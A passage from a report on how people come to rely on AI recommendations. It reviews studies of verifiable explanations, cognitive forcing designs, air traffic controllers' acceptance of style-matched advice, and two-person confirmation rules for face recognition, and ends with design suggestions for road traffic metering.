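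People may also respond to signs of uncertainty by trusting everything less. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an online experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities in pictures with an AI's help. The experiment compared a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), attempts to adjust people's reliance in such ways have reduced overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. This can happen if people reject more right answers along with more wrong ones.

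Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, under which a person should follow right answers and reject wrong ones. Suppose a person who is right 60 per cent of the time uses a system that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. By the usual definition, she relies on it too much whenever she follows one of its rare mistakes, even though following it was the best choice she could have made. Fok and Weld would judge her strategy by whether she could expect the system to do better than she would, given what she knew at the time.

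### Making a check quicker

More recommendations are worth checking when each check takes less effort. Morar's integrated traffic display reduced that effort by shortening the search for information. But a faster check helps an operator find a data fault only if the display also lets her compare sources that could disagree.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology built an air traffic display that let people compare a recommended course with the evidence in the same picture. When a person selected an aircraft, a circle appeared around it. Each point in the circle stood for a possible speed and heading, and triangles covered the combinations that would bring the aircraft too close to another one. A recommended course was safe if it lay outside the triangles.

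The display showed each aircraft at its radar position but used positions broadcast by the aircraft to draw the triangles. In some runs, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its true one. This made a dangerous gap look safe, and three of the four recommendations in the run were wrong. To find the fault, a person had to notice that a triangle did not line up with its aircraft. Half of the 16 participants could click on a triangle to highlight its aircraft, or point at an aircraft to highlight its triangle. The others had to match them by eye.

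In complex traffic, people with the highlighting were significantly more likely to identify the faulty aircraft and explain what was wrong, but they did not reject significantly more of the wrong recommendations. The rules of the simulation probably explain this. Participants could steer an aircraft only after it had received a recommendation, and many pressed "accept" to gain control of it and then chose another course. As with decision match, the button they pressed did not reliably show what they believed.

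The highlighting did not save time either. In simple traffic with a fault, participants with highlighting examined more aircraft and took longer to respond. They may have checked more because each check was easier, though some were also looking for other ways to direct the traffic. The participants were students and staff who already knew the display, and each group had eight people, so the results need confirmation from a larger experiment with professional controllers.

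#### Explanations that a person can verify

An explanation can show how a system reached its answer, or it can help a person check whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld argue that only the second kind is likely to make a person and an AI do better together than either would alone. Their main example is a maze. If an AI only reports that there is a way through, a person has to solve the maze herself to check. If it also draws the path, she can quickly check whether the line crosses a wall.

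Even a poor system can help if its explanations are good enough. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time but always lets its users see whether it is right. A person who is right 80 per cent of the time without help would accept its correct answers and solve the other 90 per cent of problems herself. Her accuracy would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 per cent. Someone who is right half the time without help would reach 55 per cent.

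Most explanations do not let people verify a program's answer. A program that rates film reviews might highlight the words that led it to call a review positive, such as "wowed" and "engaging". The reader can see why the program reached its answer but still has to read the rest of the review to find out whether the writer liked the film. Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the answer.

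| Explanation | Team beat both the person and the AI | Team beat both, but perhaps not because of the explanation | Team did not beat both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Does not allow verification | 0 | 3 | 21 |

In the middle column, people did as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence as they did with an explanation. The split is clean, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known. The tasks also differed, and people and AI may do well together on questions with easily verified answers for reasons other than the explanations. A stronger test would compare both kinds of explanation on the same task with the same AI.

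Checking an AI's explanation may also fail to show whether its answer is right. If the AI draws a path that runs through a wall, the person knows that the path is wrong, but there may still be another way out. If she has to choose the nearest of three exits, a path to one will not help much, because she cannot tell whether the others are closer. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to all three would help. An operator shown only one proposed metering rate has a similar problem, because she cannot compare it with the alternatives.

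Recent tests with AI-written answers give the theory some support. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether an AI's answers were true. Passages retrieved from the source and AI-written explanations each made them faster without lowering their overall accuracy. But people given explanations missed more of the AI's errors. Since their overall accuracy did not fall, they presumably also accepted more of its correct answers. The study accounts for the difference much as Parasuraman and colleagues might have, with retrieval automating the search for information and an explanation taking over part of the decision.

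The review of AI advisers also describes a large controlled experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they had links to sources or when a wrong explanation contradicted itself. Designers are unlikely to add contradictions on purpose, but this result shows that people can use an explanation as a reason to doubt the answer it was meant to support.

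Explanations that draw on evidence may mislead people less than smooth summaries do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) tested fact-checking explanations that extracted the relevant evidence and described how it contributed to the AI's verdict or certainty. People who saw them followed wrong advice no more often than people who saw no explanation, whereas earlier studies had found that smooth summaries could persuade people of false conclusions. However, the evidence-based explanations came from only one type of model, and a more capable model might write more convincing errors.

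People given evidence may not examine it. *VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for checking AI answers about food science, cites a study by Li and colleagues in which even experts trusted wrong answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking diagrams. Some of the Berlin students also opened every reading and still followed a wrong diagnosis. Designers should therefore test whether people catch errors with a new display, not just whether they open it or like it.

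### Asking for the person's answer first

Requiring people to commit to an answer before they see the system's recommendation gives them something to compare it with. It also keeps them from looking only for evidence that fits the recommendation while they form that answer. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function, a term that also covers making people wait for a recommendation or ask to see it.

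Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), compared three forcing designs with ordinary AI explanations in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Forcing designs also take time. Operators who have to work out every metering rate before seeing the computer's don't save any effort, although they do get a second opinion.

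*Justified or Just Convincing?* criticizes forcing functions, like other attempts to curb reliance, for cutting overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. *VArify* offers a possible reason, that such designs encourage people to reflect but do not show them where the fault lies. Results from other studies fit this explanation. Morar's participants were no more accurate when they answered before the computer, and the radiologists who judged bone age before opening the AI result mostly kept their first opinion when the two disagreed. Fok and Weld suggest that forcing might work better with explanations that people can verify, which seems more promising than delay alone because such explanations would reduce the effort of engaging with the problem.

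### Matching the operator's own style

Experts may reject a good recommendation because they would have solved the problem differently. An air traffic controller who likes to turn one aircraft behind another has to study a proposal to slow that aircraft instead before she can tell whether it is safe. If the system proposes what she would have done, she can recognise the solution at once.

Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, tested whether 16 experienced air traffic controllers responded differently to recommendations that matched their own solutions. In a first simulation, each controller dealt with the same conflict between aircraft four times without knowing it was repeated. Westin then presented either that controller's own solution or a colleague's contrasting one, both safe, as the computer's recommendation. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, rated them higher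 and responded to them faster. Even so, they disagreed with their own solutions in 25 per cent of cases.

One study tested whether five controllers disliked advice because it came from a machine. They slightly preferred a human adviser in their questionnaires, but their behaviour in the simulator showed no such preference. Another study gave nine trainees two versions of the display. The trainees understood the more detailed version better, but it also led them to solve more conflicts by changing speed. A recording of how they had worked with the plainer display may therefore no longer have matched what they wanted.

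The last study examined how consistently controllers solved the repeated conflicts. They usually kept to the same general plan, such as which aircraft should pass behind the other, but varied the details, such as whether to turn left or right. They also disagreed with one another. So a system could learn a controller's general approach but would have trouble predicting the exact instruction she wanted.

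The later MAHALO project used machine learning to build recommendations for air traffic controllers. It compared advice based on each controller's own style with advice based on the group's average and advice that was optimal by the project's own standard. *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, a report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research website, says that controllers often responded better to personal advice but in some cases preferred the group or optimal version. Explaining the advice in more detail had no strong effect overall. However, controllers whose usual distance between aircraft was close to the optimal system's target responded as well or better when shown more of its reasoning, which suggests that explanations mainly persuade people who already agree with the aim.

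These studies measured acceptance, and both of Westin's solutions were safe, so they do not show whether controllers would catch a bad recommendation in their own style. Westin warns that matching a controller's style can increase trust regardless of how well the system performs, so controllers might miss the error. Matching also makes the system's judgement less independent of the controller's. A system that copies a controller's habits will tend to copy her mistakes, so its agreement with her is weak evidence that she is right.

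CORDIS adds that a recommendation can increase a controller's work, because she may still find her own solution and then compare it with the computer's. Each of the project's recommendations changed the course of only one aircraft, so controllers who preferred to turn both aircraft slightly always had a mismatch to resolve.

### Requiring confirmation by rule

Lawmakers and police forces have sometimes made checking compulsory where a mistake could deprive someone of their liberty. The European Union's AI Act requires it for remote biometric identification, which includes systems that pick a person out of a crowd by their face. An organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or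 asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

A second person helps only if she is likely to catch what the first one misses. If each misses one false match in ten and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred. But face recognition systems tend to produce false matches that closely resemble the wanted person. The same resemblance may fool both checkers, so two people comparing the same photographs may do little better than one. The act at least requires them to check separately, which discourages the second person from copying the first.

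Many American police departments tell officers to treat a face recognition match only as a lead, which they must support with other evidence before an arrest. In *Arrested by AI* (2025), MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer of The Washington Post examined 23 departments with detailed records and found that 15 had arrested people identified by the software without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against the department's own policy. A written requirement was not enough to prevent such arrests, but the figure counts departments, so it does not show how often officers broke the rule.

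Some checks do not independently confirm the computer's result. After a face recognition match, an officer may put the matched person's photograph in a line-up and ask a witness to choose. The witness is likely to choose that person too, because the software has already selected someone who resembles the offender. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 based on a face recognition match, and a 2024 settlement forbade the department to make arrests based only on a match or on a line-up that directly followed one. This rule is better than "confirm the result" because it specifies which confirmation does not count.

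### What a traffic control designer could adopt

Morar tested two of these design changes on a road traffic task. Asking people for their own answer first made no clear difference to accuracy. The integrated display saved about four seconds per trial without significantly changing accuracy, so a designer could reasonably put the data for each ramp beside it on the map. The designer could also add highlighting like that in the Delft display, so that selecting a recommendation marks the ramp, the graph and the sensors it came from. This should help people notice mismatched ramp numbers, which Morar's weaker students overlooked, although nobody has tried it for that purpose.

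Updated confidence ratings helped pilots, and practice with a wrong diagnosis helped the Berlin students, but both results come from simulators in other fields. Before using either measure in a control room, a designer would need to find out whether operators still catch a high-confidence recommendation based on a broken sensor. The results give less reason to make operators enter their own rate before seeing the recommendation. Matching recommendations to an operator's style could hide errors, because the best rate depends on the traffic rather than on her preferences.

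Other measures are still proposals. A system could lower its confidence when sensor readings are missing or a camera and a road sensor give conflicting readings. It could also show the expected total time spent for several metering rates instead of one, following Fok and Weld's suggestion about the three exits. The operator could then see what she would give up by choosing another rate, although all the forecasts would come from the same program and might share its errors. For ramps that the computer coordinates, the display could show which stretch of road is about to fill up and when, so the operator can see why the computer is holding cars back.

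*Automation and Human Factors*, from the World Road Association (PIARC), advises designers to keep operators informed about any activity in which they may have to intervene, and not to fully automate activities that help them understand the situation. This is practical advice rather than a tested design. A system that changes metering rates all day without telling operators, and involves them only when something goes wrong, would go against it.

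A rule requiring two people to confirm a recommendation would be too slow for changes to metering rates, which an operator can easily reverse. It might suit a recommendation to close a motorway if the second person used a different source, such as a patrol at the scene. Operators could follow the British practice of setting a speed limit and a warning sign while they wait for the second person's answer.
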